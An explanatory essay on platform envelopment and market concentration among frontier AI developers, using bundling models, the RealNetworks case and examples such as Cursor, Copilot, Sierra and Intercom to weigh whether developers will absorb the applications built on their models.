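# Platform envelopment and concentration among frontier AI developers

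## What platform envelopment is, and how the AI industry is layered

In platform envelopment, a company with many customers in one market enters a neighbouring market by adding its own version of a product sold there to something its customers already have. Microsoft entered the markets for web browsers and media players this way in the 1990s, by putting its own versions into Windows. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a handful of others are frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. Envelopment is relevant to them because they both rent their models to other firms and sell finished products to businesses and the public. An application maker, a company whose product runs on a rented model, therefore buys its most important input from a firm that may be competing for the same users.

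If developers take over most of what application makers now sell, the few companies that train the models will receive more of the industry's money and make more of its decisions. Those companies decide how much to spend on safety, how much outsiders may inspect and how fast to release models. Envelopment therefore raises questions about oversight and about racing between developers.

### From chips to applications

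Chip designers such as Nvidia form the bottom layer of the industry. They sell processors to cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which install them in data centres and rent out the computing capacity. Chips and other equipment account for around 80% of a data centre's cost, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), an account of the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 before offering shares to the public. Frontier developers need computing capacity to train a model and then to run it for as long as it is on sale.

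They earn the money back in two ways. Application makers and other businesses pay by use to send requests to a model through an API, a programming interface. Other customers subscribe to the developer's own products, such as ChatGPT or Claude. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, traced the company's income for the first half of 2026 to these two sources, with none from advertising. In the second quarter, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing. Tully counted seven infrastructure contracts, with Microsoft, Amazon, SpaceX and others, worth $630 billion together, and Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of that amount. A firm with such bills has good reason to look for revenue wherever people use its models, including in applications.

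One company can work in several layers. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and sells applications. Google and Amazon are Anthropic's two largest suppliers of computing, and Rijo notes that both also own stakes in Anthropic and resell its models through their cloud marketplaces. An application maker can therefore buy access to Claude from Anthropic, Google or Amazon. Anthropic has begun to buy chips for some data centres that other firms operate.

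### One request, from the user to the model and back

Cursor is a program for writing code with AI. Its customer page, *Security*, describes the route a request took before SpaceX bought the company in August 2026.

Suppose a programmer using the code editor Cursor asks why a test keeps failing. Cursor has already cut the project's code into chunks and turned each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for similar text. It keeps these embeddings with Turbopuffer, a storage firm. The question becomes an embedding too, and Turbopuffer finds the nearest stored chunks. The editor then reads the matching lines from the programmer's own disk and sends them to Cursor's servers, which run on Amazon's cloud. Cursor assembles the prompt there from the question, the retrieved code, the files the programmer has looked at lately and the conversation so far. Frontier developers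 are involved only at the next step, when Cursor passes the prompt to whoever runs the chosen model. That may be OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI or Fireworks, a hosting firm that runs Cursor's own models. The answer then appears in the editor.

The programmer does not deal directly with the developer. Requests go through Cursor's servers even when the user has entered a personal OpenAI key, because Cursor builds the prompts there. One question may also involve two developers, since Cursor may send a side task such as a summary to OpenAI when the user has picked an Anthropic model. However, Cursor can lose access to the models it rents. Cursor (2026) announced on August 14 that it now belonged to SpaceX, the owner of xAI, and two weeks later OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would wind down the contract.

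Application makers can spread that risk by offering models from several developers. In July 2026, GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, offered models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, along with Kimi K2.7 Code from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Kimi is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it without the developer's servers. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, runs it on Microsoft's cloud, so no prompt reaches Moonshot. Copilot filters answers from the outside models for harmful content before the user sees them.

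Some firms go further and replace the rented model with their own for their product's central task. Intercom's customer-service agent, Fin, refines a customer's question, retrieves material from the client's documents, ranks it, writes an answer and checks it before sending. OpenAI has described Fin's use of its GPT-4.1 model. By April 2026, according to The Letter Two's *Intercom Turns Fin Into a Developer Platform* (2026), Intercom had trained its own customer-service model from an open-weight one and was selling other firms access to it.

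### Why an established platform is hard to attack

A platform is a product that other firms build on and use to reach users. For example, studios sell games to players through a games console, and the console's maker deals with both groups. A product has network effects when its value to one user depends on how many others use it. Players want a console with many games, and studios want to write games for a console with many players. A new console starts with no games or players, which Allen, Chandrasekaran and Gretz call a chicken-and-egg problem in *Platform Envelopment and Network Effects*.

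A switching cost is what a customer loses in money, time or quality by changing supplier. Multi-homing is using several competing suppliers or platforms at once. It can be cheap with credit cards but expensive with operating systems, because a second system requires more hardware, software and training.

These ideas explain why some markets end up with a single platform. In *Strategies for Two-Sided Markets*, a 2006 article for managers, Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne give three conditions for this outcome. Multi-homing costs must be high for at least one group of users, network effects must be strong for that group, and few users must want special features. American Express survives beside the much larger Visa because business travellers want a card with no preset limit, so the third condition fails. Where all three hold, a newcomer starts with few users and so has little to offer. It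 has to be much better than the incumbent and also make up for its customers' switching costs. Sony's PlayStation managed this against Nintendo with a 32-bit processor and games on CD, when Nintendo had a 16-bit processor and cartridges.

### How RealNetworks lost to a bundle

Platform envelopment is the other way in, and it does not require a better product. *Platform Envelopment*, a 2007 working paper by Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne, sets out the theory and opens with the defeat of RealNetworks. The Strategic Management Journal published the paper under the same title in 2011.

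RealNetworks invented the technology for streaming audio and video over the internet, and in 1998 it had more than 90% of the market. It gave its player to the public for free and charged media companies for the server software that streamed the material. Microsoft included Windows Media Player in Windows and added streaming software to Windows NT Server, which already handled files, printing, email and web pages. It charged nothing extra for either. Microsoft's software offered no major improvement over Real's, but media companies needed a general-purpose server anyway, and this one included streaming. Microsoft's streaming servers worked only with Microsoft's player, so when media companies switched, their audiences switched too. Eisenmann and colleagues report that by 2003, 42% of internet users in North America named Windows Media Player as their main player and 19% named Real's. This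 is a different measure from the 1998 market share, but it clearly shows that Real had lost its lead.

Real could not match Microsoft's bundle because it had no operating system, and it could not afford to cut prices for its paying customers. It gave up the streaming business for Rhapsody, a $10-a-month music subscription, formed alliances with cable and mobile phone companies, and sued Microsoft. Microsoft paid $760 million to settle the suit in 2005, a year after the European Commission had ruled against the same bundle.

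### What the bundle does

In the model of Eisenmann and colleagues, a customer judges a product by its worth, V, less its price, P, less any switching cost, SC. Worth includes the network effect. Call the attacker's established product A, the target's product T and the attacker's imitation T′. The attacker stops selling A alone and offers only A with T′, which economists call a pure bundle. A customer who used to buy both A and T must now compare V − P − SC for the bundle with V − P for T without A. (With a mixed bundle, where A stays on sale alone, the same customer can ignore the offer and carry on as before.)

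Suppose people's valuations of A and T are independent and spread evenly from zero to some maximum. A firm that sells only T does best by charging half the maximum, and half the public buys. The attacker then offers the bundle at the sum of two such prices. Anyone who values A at more than half its maximum is better off with the bundle than with T alone, so T's seller keeps only the quarter of the public who value T highly and A little. It has lost half its sales although the attacker has not undercut it, and cutting its price helps less than it would against a rival selling a single product. Network effects would increase the damage, because T becomes less valuable to its remaining users as others leave, while the bundle becomes more valuable.

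A bundle can also earn more from the same customers. Suppose a developer sells an assistant and an editing tool to two users. One values the assistant at 20 and the tool at 8, and the other values them at 12 and 16. Sold separately, the assistant earns the most at a price of 12, which both users will pay, for a total of 24. The tool earns at most 16, either at 8 from both users or at 16 from one, which brings the total to 40. Each user values the pair at 28, so a bundle at that price earns 56. The bundle earns more because the user who values the assistant more values the tool less. If the users' values for the tool were swapped, the pair would be worth 36 to one and 20 to the other, and the best bundle would earn 40, the same as selling the products separately.

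Now suppose an independent firm sells a better tool, worth 10 to the first user and 20 to the second. While it is the only seller, it can earn 20. The developer then adds its own tool to the assistant and leaves the price at 12. Both users take the assistant as before, and each now has a tool worth 8 or 16 at no extra charge. The independent tool is now worth only an additional 2 to the first user and 4 to the second, so its maker can earn at most 4, even though its tool is still the best available.

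So far the developer earns 24, the same as it would have from the assistant alone. It cannot charge 28 while the rival is there, because the second user would drop the bundle and buy the better tool by itself. The developer can earn 56 only if the rival leaves.

All this assumes that serving one more user costs nothing. That was nearly true of a media player, but an AI tool uses computing power every time someone runs it. If the editing tool costs 8 per user to run, and we ignore the assistant's costs, the bundle nets 40 and selling the products separately nets 32, so the bundle's advantage is half what it was without running costs.

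### Complements, weak substitutes and unrelated products

The conditions for a successful attack depend on how the two products relate. Complements are products that people use together, like Windows and Real's player. To envelop a complement, the attacker needs most users of each product to use the other, because it has few other advantages. Complements do different jobs, so they share few parts, and people who value one tend to value the other, so the attacker can't gain by bundling them for buyers with opposite tastes. The overlap can also be one-sided. Most users of Quicken, a personal-finance program, had Windows, but few Windows users had Quicken, and it is hard to charge all users for a program most of them never open. By that reasoning, a general assistant should envelop document editing more easily than software for dental practices.

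Weak substitutes serve the same broad purpose by different means, as Blockbuster's rental shops and Netflix's DVDs by post did. Someone who has one needs the other less, so the attacker must sell the bundle at a low price, which it can afford only if supplying both costs it much less than it would cost two separate firms. When the products are unrelated, as mobile phones and handheld games are, envelopment requires many shared users and also shared components, such as screens and batteries. But tastes for unrelated products vary independently, which leaves the most room for the kind of pricing in the two-user example.

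Eisenmann and colleagues gathered 42 cases to develop these propositions, not to test them, and graded the outcomes in 2010. The attacker largely or fully displaced the target in four cases. In thirty, it entered the market but the target held its position, and in eight the attack failed or was going badly. All four displaced products were complements, including Real's player and Netscape's browser. Outright defeat of the target was rare even though the cases came from business magazines and teaching material, which favour striking episodes and so probably overstate how often envelopment succeeds.

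An attacker may profit from envelopment even if it doesn't defeat a rival. Allen and colleagues studied how envelopment affects the attacker's original product, using sales of games consoles and other gaming platforms in several countries. Platforms that took on another device's core function, such as playing films, sold better, and their sales depended less on how many games outside studios supplied.

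Complements matter most for AI, because a model and the application that runs on it are complements. Chicago School economists argued that a monopolist gains nothing by taking over the market for a complement. Customers will pay only so much for Windows and a media player together, and a monopolist in Windows can already collect that sum through the price of Windows. The economist Michael Whinston showed that this argument holds only if the complement's market is perfectly competitive, the monopolist's product is essential for every use of the complement, and the complement has no economies of scale. None of these conditions held for Real, which had market power, made software that also ran on Macintosh computers, and had increasing returns from network effects. At least the second condition also fails for an editor that runs on several developers' models.

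### Terms that are easy to confuse with envelopment

Vertical integration means that one company owns successive stages of production, as when a developer buys its own chips or SpaceX buys an editor that can run xAI's models. It doesn't require a bundle. Tying means requiring customers who want one product to take another as well. Envelopers often use it, but so do firms that aren't trying to take over another company's platform market. Foreclosure means using control over an input to deny or worsen rivals' access to that input or to customers. A developer that withheld its newest model from a competing editor would be foreclosing without bundling anything, whereas Microsoft's bundle foreclosed Real by taking away its customers. Self-preferencing means that a platform owner treats its own products better than rivals' products on the same platform, for example by ranking them higher in search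 results. Absorption is the outcome in which a developer's own product takes most of a market that application makers had served. It can result from envelopment or from the developer's product being plainly better.

### Where the theory fits AI loosely

Envelopment theory describes one platform's attack on another, but many AI applications are customers of a model developer rather than platforms. Their makers pay for every request, so the developer controls the price and supply of its competitors' main input. Microsoft had no such control over Real, which did not pay Microsoft each time somebody played a song. The model developer also has a reason to hold back, because an application that loses its users stops buying.

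Network effects among applications are often weak as well. A programmer gains little when a stranger at another company installs the same editor. Such an application lacks the protection that envelopment is meant to overcome, so an AI developer can launch a competing product without a bundle. Weak network effects also make bundling less harmful to the application. An editor that loses half its users is about as useful as before to the other half, though it has fewer customers to cover its fixed costs. A workspace where a whole company shares documents is closer to the theory's idea of a platform.

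Multi-homing is also easier than it was with operating systems. Copilot draws on five developers' models, and a programmer can pay for both an assistant and an independent editor. The independent editor can therefore survive alongside the bundle, but at a lower price. With or without network effects, someone who already pays for an assistant that includes an editing tool will pay extra only for what the independent editor does better. That advantage shrinks whenever the assistant's developer improves its own tool faster than the independent editor improves.

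## The case that developers will absorb the applications built on their models

People who expect absorption think model developers need to build applications themselves, because rival models are too alike to earn much on their own, while applications bring in money, training data and customers who find it hard to leave. Each new model also does more of the work that once required a separate product. Many people in the AI industry had earlier expected developers to resemble cloud companies, which leave most applications to their customers.

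*Up the Stack*, by Arvind Narayanan and Akash Kapur, gives the fullest version of the argument. Narayanan is a computer scientist at Princeton, and Kapur is a fellow there and at the think tank New America. They wrote in mid-2026 that developers will most likely find lasting profits in the layers closer to the user. They don't predict that every independent application will disappear, and they expect developers to face strong competition from established software companies, notably Microsoft.

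### Similar models sell at close to cost

The argument begins with the Bertrand paradox, in which competition between just two sellers is enough to wipe out the profit a single seller would have made. Suppose two developers offer models that customers regard as identical, and a task costs each developer $1 to run. If one charges $3, the other can charge $2.90 and take all the customers. The first then charges $2.80, and the cuts go on until both charge $1 and neither earns anything towards the cost of training.

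Narayanan and Kapur think model access fits this theory unusually well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make models that perform similarly, and customers can compare them using hundreds of public benchmarks. Training methods spread quickly, so the three have similar costs. Unlike railways, which often had local monopolies, each developer can serve the whole world. Routing software, which passes requests to different developers' models, makes it easy to change supplier. If the three tried to keep prices high together, cheaper and slightly less capable models would undercut them.

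Sasan Goodarzi, chief executive of the software company Intuit, also called large language models commodities in early March 2026, according to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026). The venture capitalist Tunguz reported in *A Change in AI Strategy* (2026) that prices had dropped 41% while usage rose 50%, and that OpenAI had cut the price of its Luna models by more than 80%. But lower prices don't necessarily reduce profits. Narayanan and Kapur themselves point out that efficiency gains drive much of the fall in prices, and that cheaper models may attract enough new use to make up for it. Shrinking profit margins on API sales would be better evidence that models are becoming commodities.

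### Computing bills exceed what model access can earn

Mihir Kshirsagar, a former antitrust litigator who directs Princeton's technology policy clinic, linked commodity prices for models to developers' move into applications in a January 2026 article for Tech Policy Press. Brookings quotes his conclusion that developers "need application-layer revenue to justify the capital expenditure" on data centres, chips and energy. The market analyst Paul Kedrosky likewise concluded that "applications become the margin layer".

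The consultancy Bain calculated that in 2030 AI firms would fall $800 billion short of the annual revenue they needed to fund their capital spending. In *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, Kshirsagar and Chen (2026) raise the shortfall to over $1.5 trillion, because they think AI chips last one to three years while companies spread the cost over five or six. Their figure for physical wear comes from an unnamed Google architect, though they add that newer chips can make working ones uneconomic.

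The same accounting may help developers and their cloud partners to win customers early. Kshirsagar, in *Lifespan of AI Chips*, supposes that Microsoft spends $40 billion a year on computing hardware. Over three years that comes to about $13 billion a year, and over six to half as much. Microsoft can therefore report higher profits, raise money more cheaply and help OpenAI to charge low prices while businesses are choosing their suppliers. (It still has to pay for the chips, so the advantage depends on investors' attention to reported profits.)

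Narayanan and Kapur doubt that developers could make up for thin margins by selling more. To recover $4–8 trillion of investment in five years at a 5% net margin, the industry would need $16–32 trillion of revenue a year. The higher figure is about a quarter of today's world GDP. Anthropic alone has computing commitments of roughly $800 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

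However, developers may not be able to earn the money they need. The economists Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, agree that customers can switch models instantly, but they expect the profits to go to hardware suppliers and to the firms that put models to use. Narayanan and Kapur reply that this prediction assumes developers will keep selling only models.

Earlier infrastructure owners tried to move into their customers' businesses, mostly without success. Kshirsagar, in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, gives three reasons, using railways as one example. Regulators eventually limited what a railway could charge, so it could not take a share of the value of the crops it carried. It could not see which farms were the most profitable, and it lacked the skills to run them. Kshirsagar thinks none of these limits applies to the alliances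 of cloud companies and model developers, because nobody regulates their prices, they can observe how customers use their models, and they already sell software.

### Data from applications and from API traffic

The owner of an application can see how people work. When a programmer accepts a suggested change, rewrites it or rejects it, the editor can record the choice, and a developer can train its next model on these records. A better model attracts more users, who create more records. People in the industry call this loop a flywheel.

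TechTalks' *How the AI arms race moved from smart models to full-stack infrastructure* (2026) describes how Cursor trained its Composer 2.5 model, starting from the open-weight Kimi K2.5 and using records of how programmers used its editor. Composer was faster and cheaper for everyday tasks, and programmers kept the expensive frontier models for harder problems. The loop from usage data to better models can therefore work in coding, but here it made an application maker less dependent on the frontier developers. SpaceX then bought Cursor for $60 billion in stock, which put the data and xAI's models under common ownership.

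In a stronger version of the argument, developers are running short of new human data to train on, so an application could be worth running for its data even if it made little money. Tunguz makes a related point about routing, that a company that owns the product people use can record which model handles which task well, and this can reduce the cost of training later models.

But Narayanan and Kapur describe the flywheel as "as-yet-unrealized" among business customers. Companies have been reluctant to let developers train on their documents or records of their work. Narayanan and Kapur warn that one willing customer in each industry might be enough to start it.

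Kshirsagar notes that a model supplier can tell from the number and type of API requests which applications are succeeding, and could use this information to choose which markets to enter. The supplier would hardly need to read anyone's prompts, since it could learn a good deal from how fast a customer's bill is growing. However, Kshirsagar doesn't give a case in which a supplier copied a product after studying its traffic.

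In theory, a developer might also run an application better than an outside firm can. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) compares a separate developer and application firm with a merged one. The merged firm pays no internal licence fee, so it gains more from each improvement in fitting the model to the job. It therefore puts in more effort and carries more experience into the next period. But it gives up the chance to switch when a rival releases a model that is easier to adapt. If the leading models really are alike, that loss should usually be small.

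### Better models leave less for a separate product to add

Cloud computing is a poor comparison for many AI applications because Netflix and Uber built their products with their own code and used Amazon's servers to run it. In many AI applications, the developer's model does the main work of reasoning and writing. Kshirsagar calls this "renting cognition" and expects it to give the supplier a larger share of the value.

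Suppose a user values a model's answer at 10 alone and 16 with an application's help. The application maker can charge up to 6 more than the price of the model. If the next model's answer is worth 15 alone and 17 with help, the user has a better product, but the application maker can now charge at most 2 more. Cursor's search for relevant code might lose value in this way. It helps a great deal when a model can read only a few files at once, but much less when the model can search a whole project itself.

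Coding also shows that a developer may need to add little to its existing models to compete with the applications built on them. Programmers already used Anthropic's models to write code, often through Cursor. In February 2025, Anthropic launched its own coding tool, Claude Code, built on these models, and began to compete with one of its best customers, as Brookings notes.

This part of the argument fits badly with Kshirsagar and Chen's assumption that models would stop improving much, which would make rivals' models alike and leave customer relationships as the main advantage. Models kept improving through 2026, and they must keep improving to take over what applications add. Rivals' models can keep improving and still be alike only if the leading developers advance at about the same pace, which is how Narayanan and Kapur describe the market so far.

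### One subscription covers many jobs

A developer can't count on an independent code editor for steady demand, because the editor may send each request to whichever model is best or cheapest that week. A developer that owns the editor can send every request to its own models. If the same subscription also handles email, spreadsheets and research, a customer who wants to leave has to replace all of them or pay twice.

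Narayanan and Kapur think lock-in would come mainly from what builds up around the model. A company stores documents and past conversations in the service, writes instructions for it and rearranges work around it. Staff learn the habits of one product. Some users become attached to a model's manner, and OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after they protested its removal. The strongest lock-in would come from an AI agent that works as a member of staff, and Anthropic's Claude Tag, from June 2026, is an early attempt at one. An agent that had worked with every team could hold knowledge the company had not written down anywhere else, which would make it very hard to replace.

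Evidence from consumers supports only part of this. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, studied card payments by 174 million consumers. As each provider's service came to do more, fewer of those who paid for AI used several providers, as one would expect if a single subscription can cover many jobs. But the major providers kept only 20% to 45% of their customers from one year to the next, less than many other subscription businesses, and switching rose around major model releases. These consumers seem to settle on one service but switch quite readily. Since ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions are themselves applications, developers' move into applications doesn't automatically end price competition.

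Businesses may be less likely to switch models. Kshirsagar says that connecting a model to a company's systems takes months and that contracts can run for years. He compares this with Google search, where people rarely left the default even though a rival was one click away.

### How far envelopment theory supports the argument

Theory most strongly supports the argument about a single subscription, because a general assistant probably shares many users with an editor or a research tool. The data argument resembles what Eisenmann and colleagues call economies of scope, the savings from supplying two products together. These savings are usually small for complements, but they may be larger for an AI developer, because the same trained model can run both products and data from one may improve the other.

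The motive is also partly familiar. Eisenmann and colleagues observe that the dominant firm in one layer of an industry often attacks the leaders of the next layer to get more of the profits. In the absorption argument, however, developers attack because their own layer earns too little, and that weakens the bundle. Microsoft could tie a media player to Windows because few customers could do without Windows. If models are interchangeable, a developer gains little by tying an application to model access, and the bundle has to depend on an assistant that people don't want to give up.

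Interchangeable models also make it harder for a developer to squeeze an application maker by controlling its supply. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) formally analyzes a supplier that competes with its own customers. The analysis assumes a single supplier. It applies best to customers who have built a product around a particular model's features, and less well to those who use routing software to switch between models.

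Two parts of the argument are new with AI. Microsoft had to write a media player to compete with RealNetworks, but an AI developer may find that its general-purpose model can already do an application's job. The developer also bills application companies for using its model and can see their growth in those bills, whereas Microsoft had no such bills for RealNetworks.

Eisenmann and colleagues warn that envelopment may be unprofitable for the attacker if the target can enter the attacker's market with a similar bundle. Few application makers can afford to train a frontier model from scratch, but Cursor and Intercom have taken a partial step by adapting open-weight models.

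### What the view predicts

If the argument is right, the first applications that developers absorb should be those whose value comes mostly from the model's output and whose users already pay for an assistant. Heavy API use should make these applications easier to spot. Coding tools fit this description well. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, counts 13 industry-specific tools from Anthropic, beginning with Claude Code. Anthropic released tools for finance, law and small businesses in May 2026. It used to warn customers before launching a competing product, but no longer always does.

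OpenAI has entered some markets by buying companies. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) lists acquisitions in coding, personal finance and health. All this evidence shows that developers enter markets quickly, but not that they take most of the customers.

Products that hold a company's own records should last longer. Narayanan and Kapur note that much of the data developers want is in systems such as Salesforce and SAP, where developers largely can't reach it. Some people who expect developers to absorb applications think design services such as Figma and Canva will survive as suppliers to an AI assistant. The assistant would choose which service to use, and the user would hardly notice the brand.

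Kshirsagar and Chen allow three years for low prices to win customers, and expect contracts and integration to hold those customers by years four and five. Counting from their October 2025 draft, customers would become locked in between late 2028 and late 2030. A crash might speed this up. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that dominant firms could use one to absorb rivals. In August 2026, in TechRadar's *Bad news*, Jeff McMillan predicted that most of the more than 70,000 AI companies would be gone within five years. Even if that happened, it would be weak evidence of absorption, because many young companies fail anyway.

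Narayanan and Kapur report a more specific forecast by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who expects frontier developers to let their API businesses decay to protect products with higher margins. If he is right, API sales should shrink as a share of developers' revenue, and developers may keep their best models for their own products.

Other outcomes would count against the view. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) sorts possible futures by whether models become interchangeable and whether entry takes a lot of capital. The absorption argument depends on both. If capable models become cheap to train and run, many firms can supply them and no developer controls a bottleneck. If models stay different, the developer with the best one can profit from access alone and has less need of applications. Kshirsagar adds that business customers may find it easy to switch, in which case years of low prices would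 bring no lasting advantage. The most direct evidence against absorption would be independent applications that kept their customers without cutting prices for several years after a developer launched a rival product.

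## The case that independent applications will last

People who expect independent applications to last often agree with their opponents that customers can easily swap models, but they draw the opposite conclusion. If several developers sell similar models, an application maker can choose among suppliers, and a developer that treats it badly loses the sale to a rival.

Businesses seem to be keeping that choice open. *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026) puts the share of businesses running at least three families of models at 81%, up from 68%. (A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, documents and instructions.) Developers also depend on a few large buyers. *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that two customers supplied about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, more than $3 billion, in the first half of 2026. Customers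 of that size can bargain, though a cloud company that resells Claude would bargain for different things than an application maker.

Bret Taylor co-founded the customer-service company Sierra and chairs OpenAI's board, so he has an interest on both sides. Speaking for Sierra, he told The Information that "agent companies will end up like the software as a service market", where profit margins are usually healthy, while model developers would look more like cloud companies, with huge revenue and uncertain margins. Kshirsagar and Kedrosky also expect thin margins on models, but they think thin margins will drive developers into applications. Taylor expects that to happen mainly in coding, which is close to the developers' own research. According to TBPN Digest's *Bret Taylor on Sierra's $350M raise* (2025), he thought law and customer service were far enough from that research to escape most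 direct competition.

### What a model does not supply

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sierra raises $1.75B at a $30B valuation for AI customer service agents* that the insurer Guardian recently gave Sierra's agents a million dental calls a year. To settle such a call, an agent has to identify the caller, find out what the policy covers, apply the insurer's rules and record the result. A new model may handle the conversation better, but it doesn't come with access to Guardian's systems or approval from its compliance staff. Sierra also charges by result, such as a resolved problem or a paid claim, so it bears the cost of calls its agents fail to resolve. Sierra's founders say that some of the "oldest, most regulated companies" are adopting AI fastest.

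Frontier developers could offer the same terms. They already sell connectors to common business software and send their own staff to work with Fortune 500 companies, as Beliūnas (2026) notes in *Build Where AI Labs Can’t Follow*. But they would have to repeat this work in every industry, and a specialist has a head start.

Beliūnas thinks the safest firms, including Harvey and Sierra, run regulated work with many steps, own their customers' records or outcomes, and gain from each new model. A better model can lower or raise what an application maker can charge on top of the model's price. It might cut that amount from 6 to 2, for example. But if the next model is worth 15 to an insurer by itself and also lets a service agent settle claims that used to need a person, the agent might be worth 25, and its maker could charge up to 10. A better model probably raises the amount where the old model's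 mistakes kept the application from finishing a job.

The argument from records favours older companies over young ones, because older companies hold most of the records. *Where Are the Killer AI-Native Application Companies?* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) lists established software vendors among the threats to AI start-ups, along with customers who use coding agents to build their own tools. Salesforce agreed in June 2026 to buy Fin for $3.6 billion. Thomson Reuters, which already sells legal research to law firms, spent $40 million on its own model, built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. It launched the model within days of a new legal product that runs on Claude. *Thomson Reuters Launches $40M LLM Built on Qwen* (Blake, 2026) reports that products with generative AI make up 32% of the company's annualised contract value. Applications could therefore remain outside the frontier developers' control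 while many of the start-ups that pioneered them disappear.

### Why a platform owner may want others to build

A platform owner may also earn more from other firms' applications than from its own. *Platform Ecosystems: How Developers Invert the Firm* (Parker, Van Alstyne and Jiang, 2016) models the choice between the two. Its "developers" are the outside firms that build on a platform, which are the application makers here.

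In the model, the owner's core product is worth V. The owner gives outside firms free use of a share σ of it, as code, tools and interfaces, and so earns only V(1 − σ) from the core. Outside firms build applications in two rounds, and the owner takes half the earnings. After the first round the owner makes the firms' work public, so everyone can build on it in the second. This multiplies the owner's second-round income by N^α, where N is the number of outside firms and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly returns diminish. With α at one half, 100 firms multiply that income by 10 and 400 firms by 20.

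With only one outside firm, the owner does better to build applications in-house, because it gives nothing away, can use the whole core and charges full price. Once there are enough outside firms, the multiplier outweighs these advantages. Most new value then comes from people the owner doesn't employ and may never have heard of, which is what Parker and colleagues mean by inverting the firm. The owner also doesn't have to guess which applications will succeed.

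Competition between platforms strengthens the case for openness. It lowers what an owner can charge for the core, so the owner loses less revenue by giving part of it away. In the model, doubling the number of competing platforms doubles the optimal share of the core to open, until the owner opens all of it.

In the same model, however, the platform owner absorbs its partners' work. SAP, the German business-software company, tells outside firms which functions it will not build for the next 18 to 24 months. After that, it may build their inventions into its own product. In the model, the best length for this protected period gets shorter as more firms join, and competition between platforms does not lengthen it. Parker and colleagues add that an owner may close its platform once the core is valuable enough to sell without outside help, and they think Google did this with Android. Their model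 therefore gives good reason to expect a steady supply of independent applications, but much weaker reason to expect any particular one to last.

The theoretical model also fits AI loosely. Frontier developers charge for API access, so letting others build applications costs them less than it costs the platform owner in the model. But the model's multiplier depends on shared code, and application makers keep their code private.

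### Taking the profit in the price of the input

Even a developer with the only adequate model might leave applications alone. By the single-monopoly-profit argument, which the Chicago School applied to Windows, the developer could take its profit through the price of the model, and it would gain when other firms used the model well.

Farrell and Weiser (2003) illustrate this in *Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies* with a monopoly maker of games consoles. When studios compete, the games are worth $100 to each console owner. If the console maker takes over the games market, it earns $20 per customer on games, but the games are now worth only $70, so customers will pay $30 less for the console. The takeover loses $10 per customer. It would be profitable if the console maker earned $40 on games, but then the takeover would normally have raised the total value as well.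 The console maker also gains if it adds its own games and raises the value to $105, because it can charge $5 more for the console even if it only breaks even on the games. By the same reasoning, a developer with a unique model should raise its API price and let Harvey and Sierra find the customers, unless it can do their job better.

Of the eight exceptions Farrell and Weiser list, potential competition is probably the most serious for AI application makers. Netscape's browser ran on Windows but could eventually have made the choice of operating system unimportant, and Microsoft set out to defeat it. A code editor that sends requests to whichever model is cheapest is a similar threat to a model developer, and its maker may later train its own model, as Cursor did. Owning the applications also protects a developer from new rivals, which would then have to build applications as well as a good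 model.

Price discrimination is another likely motive. The same thousand words of output may be worth far more to a law firm than to a student, but the API price is about the same for both. A developer that owns the legal product can charge lawyers more.

Whinston's exception, incomplete complementarity, arises when people can use the application without the platform. Farrell and Weiser give the example of a resort's only hotel taking over the restaurants. Higher meal prices make guests less willing to pay for rooms, but the hotel also collects those prices from day-trippers, who don't rent rooms. Users of an independent editor who prefer a rival developer's model are like the day-trippers. The exception also requires economies of scale or network effects in the application, and these look modest for many AI applications.

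Two more exceptions matter mainly for the newest models. Bargaining problems arise when an inventor has to negotiate for access and fears having to hand over the invention cheaply. An API with published terms avoids most of this, but the problem returns if a developer approves customers one by one. Option value matters because antitrust law tends to treat closing an open platform more harshly than never opening it. Suppose monopolising applications would earn $10 per customer, and leaving them open would add either $6 or $12 to the platform's value, with equal chances. The owner would like to open the platform first and close it if the added value turns out to be $6. If it can't close the platform later, it will monopolise applications from the start, because a certain $10 is better than an average of $9. A developer in that position might never offer its new model through the API.

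The other three exceptions tell us less about AI. Managers may misjudge their interests, as Apple arguably did when it refused to license its operating system, but that could happen in any industry. A firm may refuse access in one market for fear that regulators will demand it in another, but this is speculative for AI. Under what Farrell and Weiser call Baxter's Law, a firm whose platform price is regulated looks for profit in unregulated applications. Nobody regulates model prices, but competition may hold them down and give developers much the same motive.

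### Commodity or scarce input

The main weakness in the absorption argument is that competition between models would not give developers the power to exclude anyone. If models are commodities, developers have a strong motive to enter applications, but an application maker that one developer refuses can buy from another. A developer with a scarce model can shut rivals out, but it has less need to enter applications because it can charge a high price for access.

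The best reply is that most tasks may be within reach of many models, but the hardest within reach of only a few. Suppose a lawyer gives an assistant a hundred tasks a week. Any of five models can do ninety of them, so competition keeps the price of that work close to cost. Only one developer's newest model can do the other ten. If the developer keeps that model for its own legal product, the lawyer has a reason to move all hundred tasks there, since using two products is a nuisance. The developer can therefore win all the lawyer's business by being the only one able to do a tenth of it. It also still has a motive to enter the legal market, because supplying a model for the other ninety tasks earns so little.

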